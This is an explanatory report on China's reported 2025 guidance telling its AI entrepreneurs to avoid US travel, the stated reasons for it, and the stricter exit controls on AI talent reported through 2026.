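# China's reported advice to its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States (2025)

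## What was reported, and how the guidance worked

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's leading artificial intelligence (AI) entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The advice was unpublished, and the newspaper cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter". According to the Journal, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about Chinese progress in AI, and that executives might be detained and used as bargaining chips in talks between the two governments.

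Reuters summarised the article, and outlets around the world carried the summary over the weekend. Free Malaysia Today (2025) ran it on Saturday 1 March, and such accounts are why the news is often dated to March. Nover (2025), in the newsletter GZERO AI, says the article was published on Saturday, while the Reuters reporter Timsina (2025) says Friday, local time. This account relies on Reuters and other outlets for the Journal's findings. The fullest version is *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

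### The six weeks before the report

DeepSeek, a small AI company from the eastern province of Zhejiang, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The company claimed that its models matched or beat those of OpenAI and Google at much lower cost. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) put DeepSeek's staff at 143 and described a wave of "more or less sincere panic" in Silicon Valley. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the hedge fund High-Flyer, has led DeepSeek since 2023, and R1 made him the best-known figure in Chinese AI within weeks.

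France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Heads of government attended, as did company chiefs including Sam Altman of OpenAI. The organisers also wanted Liang to attend.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, then met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February. Xinhua published the official notice, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). According to China Daily (2025), the previous such meeting was in 2018. The guests included Liang, Ren Zhengfei of the telecoms company Huawei, representatives of the robot maker Unitree, and Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, who had been out of public view since late 2020. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, took Liang's presence as a sign that the government now treated AI as a core part of national strategy. Reuters reported that Xi urged the entrepreneurs to "show their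 talent", and Nover adds that he asked them to keep a "sense of national duty".

Eleven days later, on the day of the Journal's article, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, to strengthen national security, including in AI. Reuters reported the speech alongside the travel story. The speech shows what concerned the leadership that week, but neither Reuters nor the other outlets connect it to the travel guidance.

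### The terms, step by step

The guidance came from authorities in the technology hubs of Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* and Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* both list these places without naming an agency, so it is unclear whether local officials acted on their own or passed down a central government decision. Reuters mentions one founder who cancelled a trip after "instructions from Beijing". That phrase would normally mean the central government, but here it could also mean the city's authorities.

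Reuters describes two groups who received the advice. Its opening sentence covers top AI entrepreneurs and researchers, and mentions only the United States as a destination. The article later reports that officials discouraged executives at leading companies in AI "and other strategically sensitive industries, such as robotics" from visiting the United States *and its allies*. No outlet published a list of companies or a rule about seniority, so outsiders can't tell how far down a company the advice reached, or whether university professors heard the same thing as chief executives.

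The mention of allies widens the guidance considerably, since the United States is allied with most of Western Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Asia Business Daily sometimes writes "Western countries", which taken literally would exclude Japan and South Korea. Reuters' broader wording is probably closer to the original, since Asia Business Daily also uses "allied countries" when describing the detailed terms.

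Executives could still go if the trip was absolutely necessary, according to Reuters, or urgent, according to The Decoder. Neither outlet explains who decided what counted as necessary. The traveller seems to have made the first judgement, because the next step was to notify the authorities rather than ask their permission.

Executives who decided to travel had to report their plans before leaving, which gave officials a chance to object. After returning to China, they had to brief the authorities on what they had done abroad and whom they had met. Even if officials didn't object to a trip, the briefing requirement could give a founder a reason to skip some meetings. The coverage from early 2025 doesn't establish whether this happened.

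Reuters describes both reporting duties as applying only to executives. *Tech race* (2025), a two-sentence item from the German news service Table.Media, applies them to top AI researchers as well. The difference may only be a result of condensing the story.

### Why this was not a formal ban

Chinese authorities can issue exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, but none of the coverage describes exit bans on AI leaders at this stage. Nor does it describe a permit system or a penalty for ignoring the advice. The Decoder, Asia Business Daily and Nover each say explicitly that there was no official or outright ban. Stricter measures followed in 2026. Bloomberg Law, in *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), reported an approval requirement in May, and ABC News, in *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), reported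 new border rules in September.

The outlets used different verbs for the same facts, though none of those quoted here wrote "ordered". Reuters opens with "instructing" and later switches to "discouraged". The Decoder uses "advising" in its first line and "clear instructions" a few paragraphs later. Nover uses "warning", and StratNews Global's *China Advises AI Leaders To Avoid Travel To US, WSJ Reports* uses "advised". Table.Media uses "told to stop" in its headline but "advises" in its text. The American radio station WLS-AM writes of "firm guidance" and adds that there was no outright ban.

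All of the outlets were paraphrasing one newspaper article, so an editor's choice of "instructing" over "advising" adds no information about what officials told anyone. Asia Business Daily is more useful because it separates the travel advice from the reporting requirement. In its account, officials *recommend* that executives avoid the United States and its allies, and *instruct* those who go anyway to report before and after the trip. Reuters similarly used "discouraged" for the travel and "instructed" for the reporting. On this reading, executives could decide whether to travel but had to report their trips.

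There was no formal ban, but advice from the officials who oversee one's industry is hard to treat as optional. The lack of a stated penalty may not have reassured founders much, so the legal position alone doesn't show how free they felt to travel.

China gave its AI leaders this advice privately, though it publishes some travel advice. In April 2025, for example, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism issued a risk alert for Chinese tourists going to the United States. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian publicly defended the alert and blamed American pressure for it, as Global Times reported in *Chinese FM responds to question about risk alert for Chinese tourists* (2025).

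### The two cases

The Journal gave two examples. Liang declined the invitation to Paris, and the founder of another major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a planned trip to the United States in 2024.

Liang's refusal to travel to Paris is the best-known case, but it is weaker evidence of the guidance than it seems. Because France is an American ally, the trip would fall under the wider version of the guidance, for executives at leading companies, but not under the headline version, which concerned travel to the United States. More importantly, Reuters gives no reason for his refusal. It reports that Liang declined and, in the next sentence, that the other founder cancelled "following instructions from Beijing". Other outlets make the causal link that Reuters does not. The Decoder introduces Liang with "for instance", directly after the terms of the guidance, and Asia Business Daily writes that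 "because of this" people declined invitations or cancelled trips. Both may have read the Journal correctly.

Reports at the time were somewhat unclear about whether Liang attended the Paris summit. On 4 February the French presidency spoke only of "talks" on hosting him, according to *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025). Daily Sabah listed him among the invited guests but noted that it was unclear whether he would come. On 11 February the Chinese business site TMTPost ran the headline *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025), but its text states only that he was invited. The Journal's later report that he declined is more specific and more credible than that headline, though it also comes from unnamed sources.

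Liang may also have been absent simply because he avoids public events. Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek* describes an "extremely low profile" before 20 January 2025, with two rare interviews, both to the same Chinese outlet. In the week of the Paris summit, the Communist Party chief of Zhejiang held a technology symposium for local companies. Alibaba's cloud business and Unitree took part, but DeepSeek did not. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) thought it likely that the company had refused, perhaps because it keeps to itself and makes exceptions only for national leaders such as Xi and Premier Li Qiang. This is a sensible guess by outside analysts. If it is right, Liang was also turning down invitations within China, which travel guidance would not explain. He still seemed to avoid publicity in 2026, when Digital Today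 found that a researcher named Chen was the most visible person at the launch of DeepSeek's V4 model.

Xi sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as his special representative, as Dang reported in *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*. Liang was therefore not joining a general Chinese boycott. Officials could still have asked him to stay home, since he knows DeepSeek's technical secrets and lacks a vice-premier's diplomatic protection. His refusal is consistent with the guidance but is weak evidence for it.

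The unnamed founder's case is better evidence that the guidance affected travel, because the Journal's sources said the founder cancelled a trip to the United States on instructions. If they are right, the "advice" was enough to stop at least one person's trip. But nobody can check the account, because the coverage leaves out the founder's name and company, the month, and the purpose of the trip.

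The trip cancelled in 2024 predates R1's release, so the practice did not begin with DeepSeek's success, although much of the coverage told the two stories together. One cancelled trip can't show how common such instructions were in 2024, and none of the accounts gives a starting date for the general guidance. Officials may have started with individual founders and extended the instructions into general guidance in early 2025, or the general guidance may already have existed and the Journal learned of it later.

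### What stands behind the report

All the coverage is based on the Journal's report. Reuters attributed each of the terms to the Journal and did not claim to have confirmed any of them independently. The other outlets relied on the Journal or on Reuters. Nobody produced a document or quoted an official by name, and no executive publicly described receiving the guidance. The White House and China's State Council Information Office, which handles the government's press relations, did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment.

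A denial would most naturally have come from the Foreign Ministry, which briefs foreign reporters most weekdays. The transcript of its first briefing after the news, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 3, 2025* (2025), covers tariffs, Ukraine and the repatriation of Chinese nationals from Thailand, but includes no question about AI travel. Nor do the transcripts for 4, 5 and 6 March. On 7 March the ministry replaced its regular briefing with a press conference by Foreign Minister Wang Yi. The closest thing to an official comment is a remark by Wang, reported by The Decoder, welcoming participants from around the world to an AI summit in China that summer. It does not address what Chinese experts were told about travelling abroad.

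The ministry publishes these transcripts itself, so they show only that it put no comment on record at those briefings, which is neither a confirmation nor a denial. The transcripts for 27 and 28 May 2026, just after Bloomberg's report on the approval requirement, also contain nothing on AI travel.

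## The reasons given, tested one by one

According to The Decoder, the Journal's sources gave four reasons for the travel guidance. Officials feared that Chinese experts would disclose confidential information abroad, that the United States would have executives detained and use them as leverage, that American companies would gain technology through acquisitions or licensing, and that skilled people would emigrate. Reuters and Asia Business Daily mention only disclosure and detention. The evidence that officials held the other two fears is therefore thinner, though nothing in the coverage contradicts it.

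### Disclosing confidential information

Most leaks on a trip would happen in ordinary conversation. The head of an AI lab knows a lot that never appears in papers, such as which training runs failed and why, how the team cleaned its data, and how many chips the company has and who supplied them. A competitor who learns that an approach failed may save months of work. Talking about chip suppliers is especially risky because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a careless remark could cut off the company's supply.

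Border checks are another way AI secrets could leak. Fortune (2024) reported a Chinese Embassy statement that American border officers had checked students' electronic devices and held some of the students for more than ten hours. The Standard's *Chinese science students tell of harassment grilling by US border officials* repeats a China Daily account, based on unnamed sources, that officers questioned four students for over ten hours and sent them home. Two of them were interested in AI research, and the questions covered their studies and internships. These accounts come from the Chinese side and don't show that anyone obtained AI secrets, though a founder's laptop would hold far more of interest than a student's.

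The obvious objection is that DeepSeek already publishes much of its work. Anyone can download the weights of R1 (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the company published a paper on how it trained the model, including a short section on attempts that failed. It is unclear what Liang could have revealed in Paris that his company had not already put online.

DeepSeek probably still has quite a lot to keep secret, even though it publishes model weights and papers. Other people can use the weights to run and adapt a model, but not to learn how to build the next one. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, and a paper covers only the failures its writers chose to describe. Plans for unreleased models are secret until launch, even at a company that later publishes everything it can. Open publication therefore reduces the amount of secret information but doesn't eliminate it.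 The argument that little is left to protect is weaker for companies that publish less than DeepSeek, and for the robotics firms that the guidance also covered.

Information can also leak without foreign travel. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers writing for the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise technology companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, oral communications or portable devices could carry controlled technology across the border. Cloud storage and remote access require no travel, and conversations with foreign visitors can take place in China, which was still inviting foreigners to its own AI summit while it discouraged these trips. Staying home would spare a founder the border search and some risky conversations over dinner, but outsiders cannot estimate how much of the total leakage that would stop.

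### Detention and the Meng Wanzhou case

The Journal compared the detention risk to the case of a Huawei executive, whom Asia Business Daily names as Meng Wanzhou. Meng was Huawei's chief financial officer and is the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei. Canadian authorities arrested her at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018, at the request of the United States, while she was travelling from Hong Kong to Mexico. *Huawei’s Meng Wanzhou Released to China After Entering into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2022 note in the American Journal of International Law, describes what followed.

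American prosecutors obtained an indictment in August 2018 but unsealed part of it only in January 2019, after the arrest. Meng was charged with bank fraud, wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The case concerned Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did most of its business in Iran and that Huawei secretly controlled. When press reports linked the two companies, Huawei's banks asked questions. In August 2013 Meng met a senior HSBC executive in Hong Kong and gave a PowerPoint presentation that described Skycom as just a business partner. HSBC kept Huawei as a customer. According to the Department's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution*, Skycom made dollar transactions worth about $100 million through the bank between 2010 and 2014, at least some of which supported work in Iran that broke American law.

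Nine days after the arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. The next day Donald Trump, then in his first term, told Reuters that he would intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal with China: "I would certainly intervene if I thought it was necessary." Both governments had spent that week insisting that the trade talks were separate from the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump comments upend US approach to Huawei, trade talks* (2018) said that he had "obliterated the distinction".

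Meng fought extradition for almost three years while under house arrest in Vancouver. The Canadians spent that time in prison, in much harsher conditions. In August 2021, a Chinese court sentenced Spavor to eleven years on espionage charges. Meng's lawyers argued that the prosecution was political and that Canada could not extradite her because it had no equivalent sanctions on financial services in Iran. A Canadian judge rejected the second argument in May 2020.

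The settlement came on 24 September 2021, before the judge had ruled on extradition. It was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and drop them later if the defendant keeps to the terms. Meng pleaded not guilty but agreed that a four-page statement of facts describing her false statements to the bank was accurate. The United States withdrew its extradition request and she flew home. China then released Kovrig and Spavor. It also let two American siblings leave the country, where an exit ban had kept them since 2018.

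American officials described all this as ordinary law enforcement, and they have a decent case. The indictment predated the arrest by months and concerned specific conduct, a Canadian court examined part of the legal argument, and Meng eventually accepted the central facts. The White House denied any link between the settlement and the release of the Canadians. China's Foreign Ministry called the charges "purely fabricated" and the arrest an attempt to hobble Chinese technology companies.

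These readings conflict less than they seem to. Trump spoke ten days after the arrest, so his remark is poor evidence that prosecutors wanted Meng as a hostage, but much better evidence that a president might trade away a valid case once the defendant was in custody. That possibility would worry Chinese officials in February 2025, when Trump was president again and the two countries were back in conflict over trade.

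The case also helps explain why the guidance extends beyond the United States. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so American prosecutors are unlikely to get custody of someone who stays in China. Canada does have such a treaty, and Meng was arrested there on her way to a third country. For an executive facing American charges, a stop in an allied country can be as dangerous as a trip to the United States. Because prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed, the executive may not learn of the charges until the arrest.

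The Meng case is a weak guide to what might happen to AI executives, because prosecutors would need an offence to charge. Meng had made false statements to a bank about business in a sanctioned country. Building a model that competes with OpenAI's is not a crime, and no American charge against Liang or a comparable founder has become public.

If Chinese AI leaders have a legal reason to fear travelling to the United States, it most likely involves chips. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against four people over exports of Nvidia chips to China. Two of them were Chinese nationals, but all four lived in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a similar case against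 the owner of a Californian technology company over AI servers. These defendants were alleged middlemen based in America, which puts them in a very different position from a visiting lab founder. But a founder whose company had used smuggled chips would have some reason to worry that an investigation might lead to them.

### What has happened to travellers since 2025

There seem to be no reports since February 2025 of a Chinese AI leader being detained while visiting the United States or one of its allies. The nearest case comes from Singapore, a close American partner rather than a treaty ally. According to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026), the authorities there held the passport of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, from June 2025 to February 2026 while they examined declarations by her company Megaspeed, which had received servers with Nvidia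 chips. They let her leave with a stern warning. The case differs from Meng's because Singapore was running its own inquiry, and it complained that the Americans had given it little help.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence about the risk, since officials were discouraging the people in question from travelling. China tightened its limits in May 2026, making trips harder still, as Nusca reported in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

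Less prominent travellers have had trouble entering the United States. On 2 February 2026 a China News Service reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a Chinese company's staff who, the reporter said, had been held for close to 60 hours on arrival and then sent back. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, gave no figure, but complained that American authorities had more than once detained staff of Chinese companies for a long time before repatriating them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 2, 2026* (2026) doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether AI staff were among them. Two months later, according to the Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026), Chinese consular officials said that border officers had refused entry to about 20 scholars who held visas and were travelling to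 an academic conference. A government that wanted to use these travellers as bargaining chips would not have sent them home. The incidents lend more support to the fear about disclosure, because they involve long questioning and, in the students' case, searches of devices.

A biology case in Michigan comes closer to bargaining. Prosecutors accused three Chinese researchers of helping a colleague smuggle biological material, which their lawyers said was mostly tiny worms. The three spent more than three months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 5 February 2026, at the Justice Department's request. *China's government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms* (White, 2026) quotes defence lawyers who credited the Chinese consulate in Chicago. One recalled being told by phone that "China is negotiating with the U.S. over these three students." The prosecutors' office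 would not comment on China's role, and another defence lawyer said they did not know the details.

If the lawyers are right, detained researchers did become a subject of talks between the two governments, even if nobody arrested them for that purpose. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, worried in *U.S. Prosecution of Chinese Scientists May Have Been Abandoned* (2026) that dropping the case could weaken future investigations of academic espionage. The case had nothing to do with AI companies and came a year after the guidance, so it can't have prompted the advice, but it does make the fear look less far-fetched.

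Staying home prevents detention better than it prevents the other three harms, because an executive who never leaves China is almost entirely out of reach of an American arrest warrant.

### Selling the technology, or leaving with it

A founder who visits California can meet buyers and investors, show them unreleased work and start negotiating. The worry about acquisitions was reasonable, as Meta's later purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, suggests. But the parties can hold the same meetings by video or in Singapore, and they still have to agree on a price, get shareholders to sign and move the technology. Chinese regulators have better opportunities to intervene at those later stages than when a founder leaves the country. Song and Guan tell companies to check export controls and other rules before any change of control that would take technological assets abroad, wherever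 the negotiations happen.

Licensing is an odd worry in DeepSeek's case, since American companies can already use R1 without making a deal. The worry makes more sense for companies that keep their models closed, or for know-how that DeepSeek hasn't published.

A trip abroad can likewise make emigration easier, because a researcher can meet employers at a conference or simply not come back. Many Chinese AI researchers work in the United States, so the loss is real. But a lab can also interview a candidate online, and the candidate can resign before leaving China. Moving also takes a visa and often a family's consent, and the refusals at Seattle suggest that even people with visas can't count on getting in.

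The guidance was also poorly suited to this problem. Its detailed terms concerned executives, whose companies and wealth often tie them to China, while a younger researcher with a good publication record can move much more easily. Anyone determined to leave could call the trip urgent, report it as instructed, and not return. Only a measure that stops people at the border, such as an exit ban or passport surrender, would reliably keep them in the country.

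### Which fear fits the reporting rules

The briefing after a trip is the more revealing of the two reporting duties. It does little to prevent detention, because anyone who attends has already come home safely, although an account of questioning at the border might help the next traveller. It does even less to prevent emigration, because people who emigrate don't return to be briefed. It could reveal talks about a sale. But a list of the people an executive met is most useful to officials who want to know what has leaked and to whom.

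Chinese counter-espionage rules already used a similar procedure. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued regulations in April 2021. *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (Northwestern Polytechnical University, 2021) gives them in English. State security agencies list "key units", chosen partly by industry and foreign involvement. These organisations must instruct staff before they go abroad, supervise them while they are away and interview them when they return. Another article of the regulations calls for the same instruction and interviews for researchers on foreign exchanges. The agencies may guide organisations through meetings and "reminders and warnings", which would allow unpublished advice of the kind the Journal described.

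None of the coverage connects the guidance to these regulations, and the two don't match exactly. The regulations make the employer responsible for the interviews, whereas in 2025 the executives had to brief the authorities. Even so, officials may well have been extending a familiar counter-espionage routine to private AI companies and adding the advice not to travel.

Counter-espionage could also explain part of the concern about allies. In 2021 an employee of a state-owned company told Global Times that the company had tightened precautions for all staff travelling abroad since 2019, and gave trips to the Five Eyes countries as examples. That intelligence-sharing group consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and does not include France or Japan. Fear of leaks best explains the reporting rules, but fear of another arrest like Meng's better explains why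 officials would discourage a trip to Paris.

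## How advice grew into travel approval and exit bans

The travel guidance of early 2025 let AI leaders decide whether a trip was worth it. Over the following nineteen months, some of them lost that choice, according to press reports. One company collected passports, the government barred two founders from leaving China, and officials began to require permission before travel.

China had long restricted travel by people who worked for the state. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* lists senior researchers at public institutions, nuclear scientists and top executives of state-owned companies among those whose travel the government already limited. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, notes that state entities often hold the passports of officials and senior staff. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens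 and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that civil servants and employees of state-linked companies faced tighter rules on private trips in 2023, before DeepSeek became a concern. Most other Chinese citizens, including the staff of private AI companies, could travel freely.

### Passports at DeepSeek

In March 2025, within weeks of the Wall Street Journal's article, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to surrender their passports. Nobody has published the number of people affected, though it was probably small given DeepSeek's size.

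It is unclear whether DeepSeek or the state made the passport rule. The company may have feared losing its engineers to competitors. If officials gave the order, they were imposing compulsory limits on private AI staff more than a year before Bloomberg reported any. The Decoder also reports that officials in Zhejiang were screening investors before letting them meet DeepSeek's management, which shows close official interest in the company but not who made the rule.

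Surrendering a passport restricts an employee more than the travel guidance does, because someone without a passport can't go to any country, however urgent the trip. But it is not an exit ban. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026) explains that an employer's custody of a public official's travel documents is an internal matter, and that border officers enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. The same distinction presumably holds for a private company.

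### The Manus founders

The first reported exit bans on AI founders came a year later, over the sale of Manus, which makes an AI agent. The company began in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion, and would close Manus's operations in China. Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

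On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) summarises the report, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, summoned both men, who lived in Singapore, to Beijing that month. It questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them to stay in China.

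When Agence France-Presse asked the Foreign Ministry about this the next day, spokesperson Lin Jian replied that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). On 27 April the Commission announced that it had blocked the acquisition and told the parties to "unwind the deal". Gordon (2026) pointed out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that this would be hard, since Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors had already received their money. Meta said that the purchase had complied with the law.

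Beijing may have barred the two founders from leaving more because of the investigation than because of their AI expertise. Gordon notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it considers investigating them, so the case doesn't show that China was banning AI experts from travel in general. Moving abroad gave the founders limited protection, because the authorities could still stop them once they returned to Beijing for a meeting.

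### Permission before travel

Bloomberg reported a broader measure on 26 May 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. It said government agencies had begun to require some people in advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before any overseas trip. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment, according to ACS.

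This requirement makes travel conditional on approval, whereas executives under the 2025 guidance could go once they had notified officials. It also applies to any destination, since the reports refer to overseas travel in general.

The authorities chose people by the strategic importance of their work, not by rank alone. ACS mentions founders, researchers and executives. A young engineer who knows how to train a lab's next model could therefore need approval when the head of marketing does not, which makes sense if the aim is to protect knowledge. But Bloomberg's sources did not specify how many people or which roles were covered, so employees can't tell from the reports whether they need approval. Tom's Hardware overstates the requirement when it writes that China requires people working in AI at private firms to get approval, which implies that all of them must.

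The start date is also unclear. Bloomberg wrote in May that agencies "have begun" to impose the restrictions. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's September follow-up, dates them to the beginning of 2026. If that is right, the approval requirement may have existed before the authorities stopped the Manus founders.

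Nusca said the new elements were the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies. The reports don't cite a legal basis for the requirement or describe what happens to someone who goes to the airport without approval. Border officers could turn that person back if an agency had sent them the name. Otherwise, an employer or a regulator might impose consequences later.

### The September 2026 rules

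The 2026 exit-and-entry rules are the only control in this sequence with a published text. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed the decree. Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026) gives 22 July as the date of promulgation. The rules took effect on 15 September. Most of their nineteen articles have little to do with AI and cover matters such as safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and agencies that arrange travel documents.

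The last sentence of Article 4 is the clause that matters for AI companies. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the official Chinese text beside an English translation. The clause applies to a Chinese citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" and does so "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security". In such cases, the commerce ministry or another responsible department of the State Council, China's cabinet, "may decide to deny the person permission to leave the country".

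The exit ban of six months to three years that news reports often mention alongside the technology clause comes from a different sentence of Article 4. It applies to citizens who commit offences abroad that endanger national security and interests, and it runs from the day they return to China. A ban of the same length can follow detention for document fraud or illegal border crossing. The technology clause sets no time limit, so a ban under it could last longer than three years.

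Lawyers and officials mostly agree that the clause requires a violation. Song and Guan write that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of that person's job or employer. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University gave the same reading in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), and complained that foreign media had presented a rule about specific violations as one about anyone who seems a potential threat. The complaint is partly fair, since Reuters' opening sentence described the rules as barring citizens "deemed a potential threat" without mentioning a violation.

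CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises on export controls, takes a different view. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), it mentions the Manus case and argues that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever someone may endanger national security, even without a breach of export controls or a similar law. The wording of the technology clause doesn't support this, but Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, does allow such bans. It lets departments of the State Council stop any citizen whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests, without requiring a violation. The professor's two conditions therefore limit the use of the new clause, but not the government's overall power to keep an AI researcher in China.

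The new technology clause may only spell out a ground for exit bans that the old law already covered in general terms, although Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, tells multinational companies that the rules expand the grounds. The rules also add a requirement that the deciding authority give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and of the ways to challenge it. The authority can skip the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The government will often see a case about advanced AI as a national security matter, so the people most likely to be banned under the technology clause may be less likely than others to get an explanation.

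Officials justified the stricter exit controls partly by citing people who go abroad and then transfer technology illegally, according to a machine translation of their question-and-answer session posted on the trading site Webull. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, saw the rules as more evidence that China is serious about keeping key technology and know-how at home.

Many ordinary travellers worried that the rules would affect them. A Beijing resident, Miles Zheng, described social media "full of posts warning about Sept. 15" in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online discussion, responded with a post the week before the rules took effect. According to ABC News, the agency said the measures targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons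 to travel. The National Immigration Administration told Global Times much the same and said travel for tourism, family visits, study and business would not be affected.

Critics worry more about who decides than about the stated targets. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government body that handles policy towards China, argued that the rules "legalize" border practices that had no legal foundation and give enforcement agencies more discretion. Taiwan's government is not neutral, and Shen's first point seems overstated, because the older law already allowed exit bans on security grounds. His point about discretion is stronger. The phrase "or other regulations" leaves the list of violations open, possible danger is enough for a ban, a government department makes the decision, and the ban has no maximum length. The authorities could apply such a clause to a few smugglers or to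 many engineers, and the text alone doesn't make clear which they will do.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September, two weeks after the rules took effect, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now extended to some families. According to InternetUA's summary, the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip, if the government considers the executive's work critical to state security. Two sources told Bloomberg that agencies had already notified several people that their relatives needed approval to travel. The authorities reportedly plan to add more people over time.

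In *怕都跑去美國？*, published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, 黃 (2026) stresses Bloomberg's caveats that the measure does not ban all travel by these families and that it is unclear whether it covers the relatives of everyone who needs approval. Newtalk returned to the subject on 1 October, when 吳 (2026) reported in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that the government had not publicly confirmed the family rule. No further tightening seems to have become public by early December 2026.

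A rule about families makes more sense as a way to prevent emigration than as a way to prevent leaks, since an engineer's young children have no technical secrets to reveal. An executive whose family stays in China is much more likely to come back. 吳 mentions speculation that the authorities want to stop whole households from leaving, though no official has given that reason. The article also notes that older limits on sensitive state jobs sometimes applied to relatives, so officials were probably extending a familiar practice.

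The controls could also encourage some of the departures they are meant to prevent. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and moving abroad. Gordon expects some founders to set up overseas from the start. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as telling a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. It is too early to check these predictions against numbers.

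| Reported or in force | Measure | People covered | Destinations | Legal force | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Travel guidance | AI entrepreneurs and researchers; executives in AI and robotics | United States; for executives, also its allies | Advice, with duties to report | Unnamed sources (Wall Street Journal) |
| March 2025 | Passport surrender | Some DeepSeek staff | All | Unclear whether a company or state rule | Unnamed sources (The Information) |
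| March 2026 | Exit ban | Two Manus co-founders | All | Binding order | Three unnamed sources (Financial Times) |
| May 2026 | Approval requirement | Selected AI staff at private firms | All | Permission needed; legal basis unknown | Unnamed sources (Bloomberg) |
| 15 September 2026 | 2026 exit-and-entry rules | Citizens whose violations may endanger industrial or technological security | All | Published regulation | Official text |
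| 28 September 2026 | Approval requirement for relatives | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | All | Permission needed; legal basis unknown | Unnamed sources (Bloomberg) |

### One policy or several

Nobody has produced a document or an official statement that ties the measures together, and nothing in the reporting shows that the 2025 guidance caused the later ones. In this order, though, they look like a plan that began with advice and grew steadily stricter, and Bloomberg called the approval requirement a sign of "an escalation".

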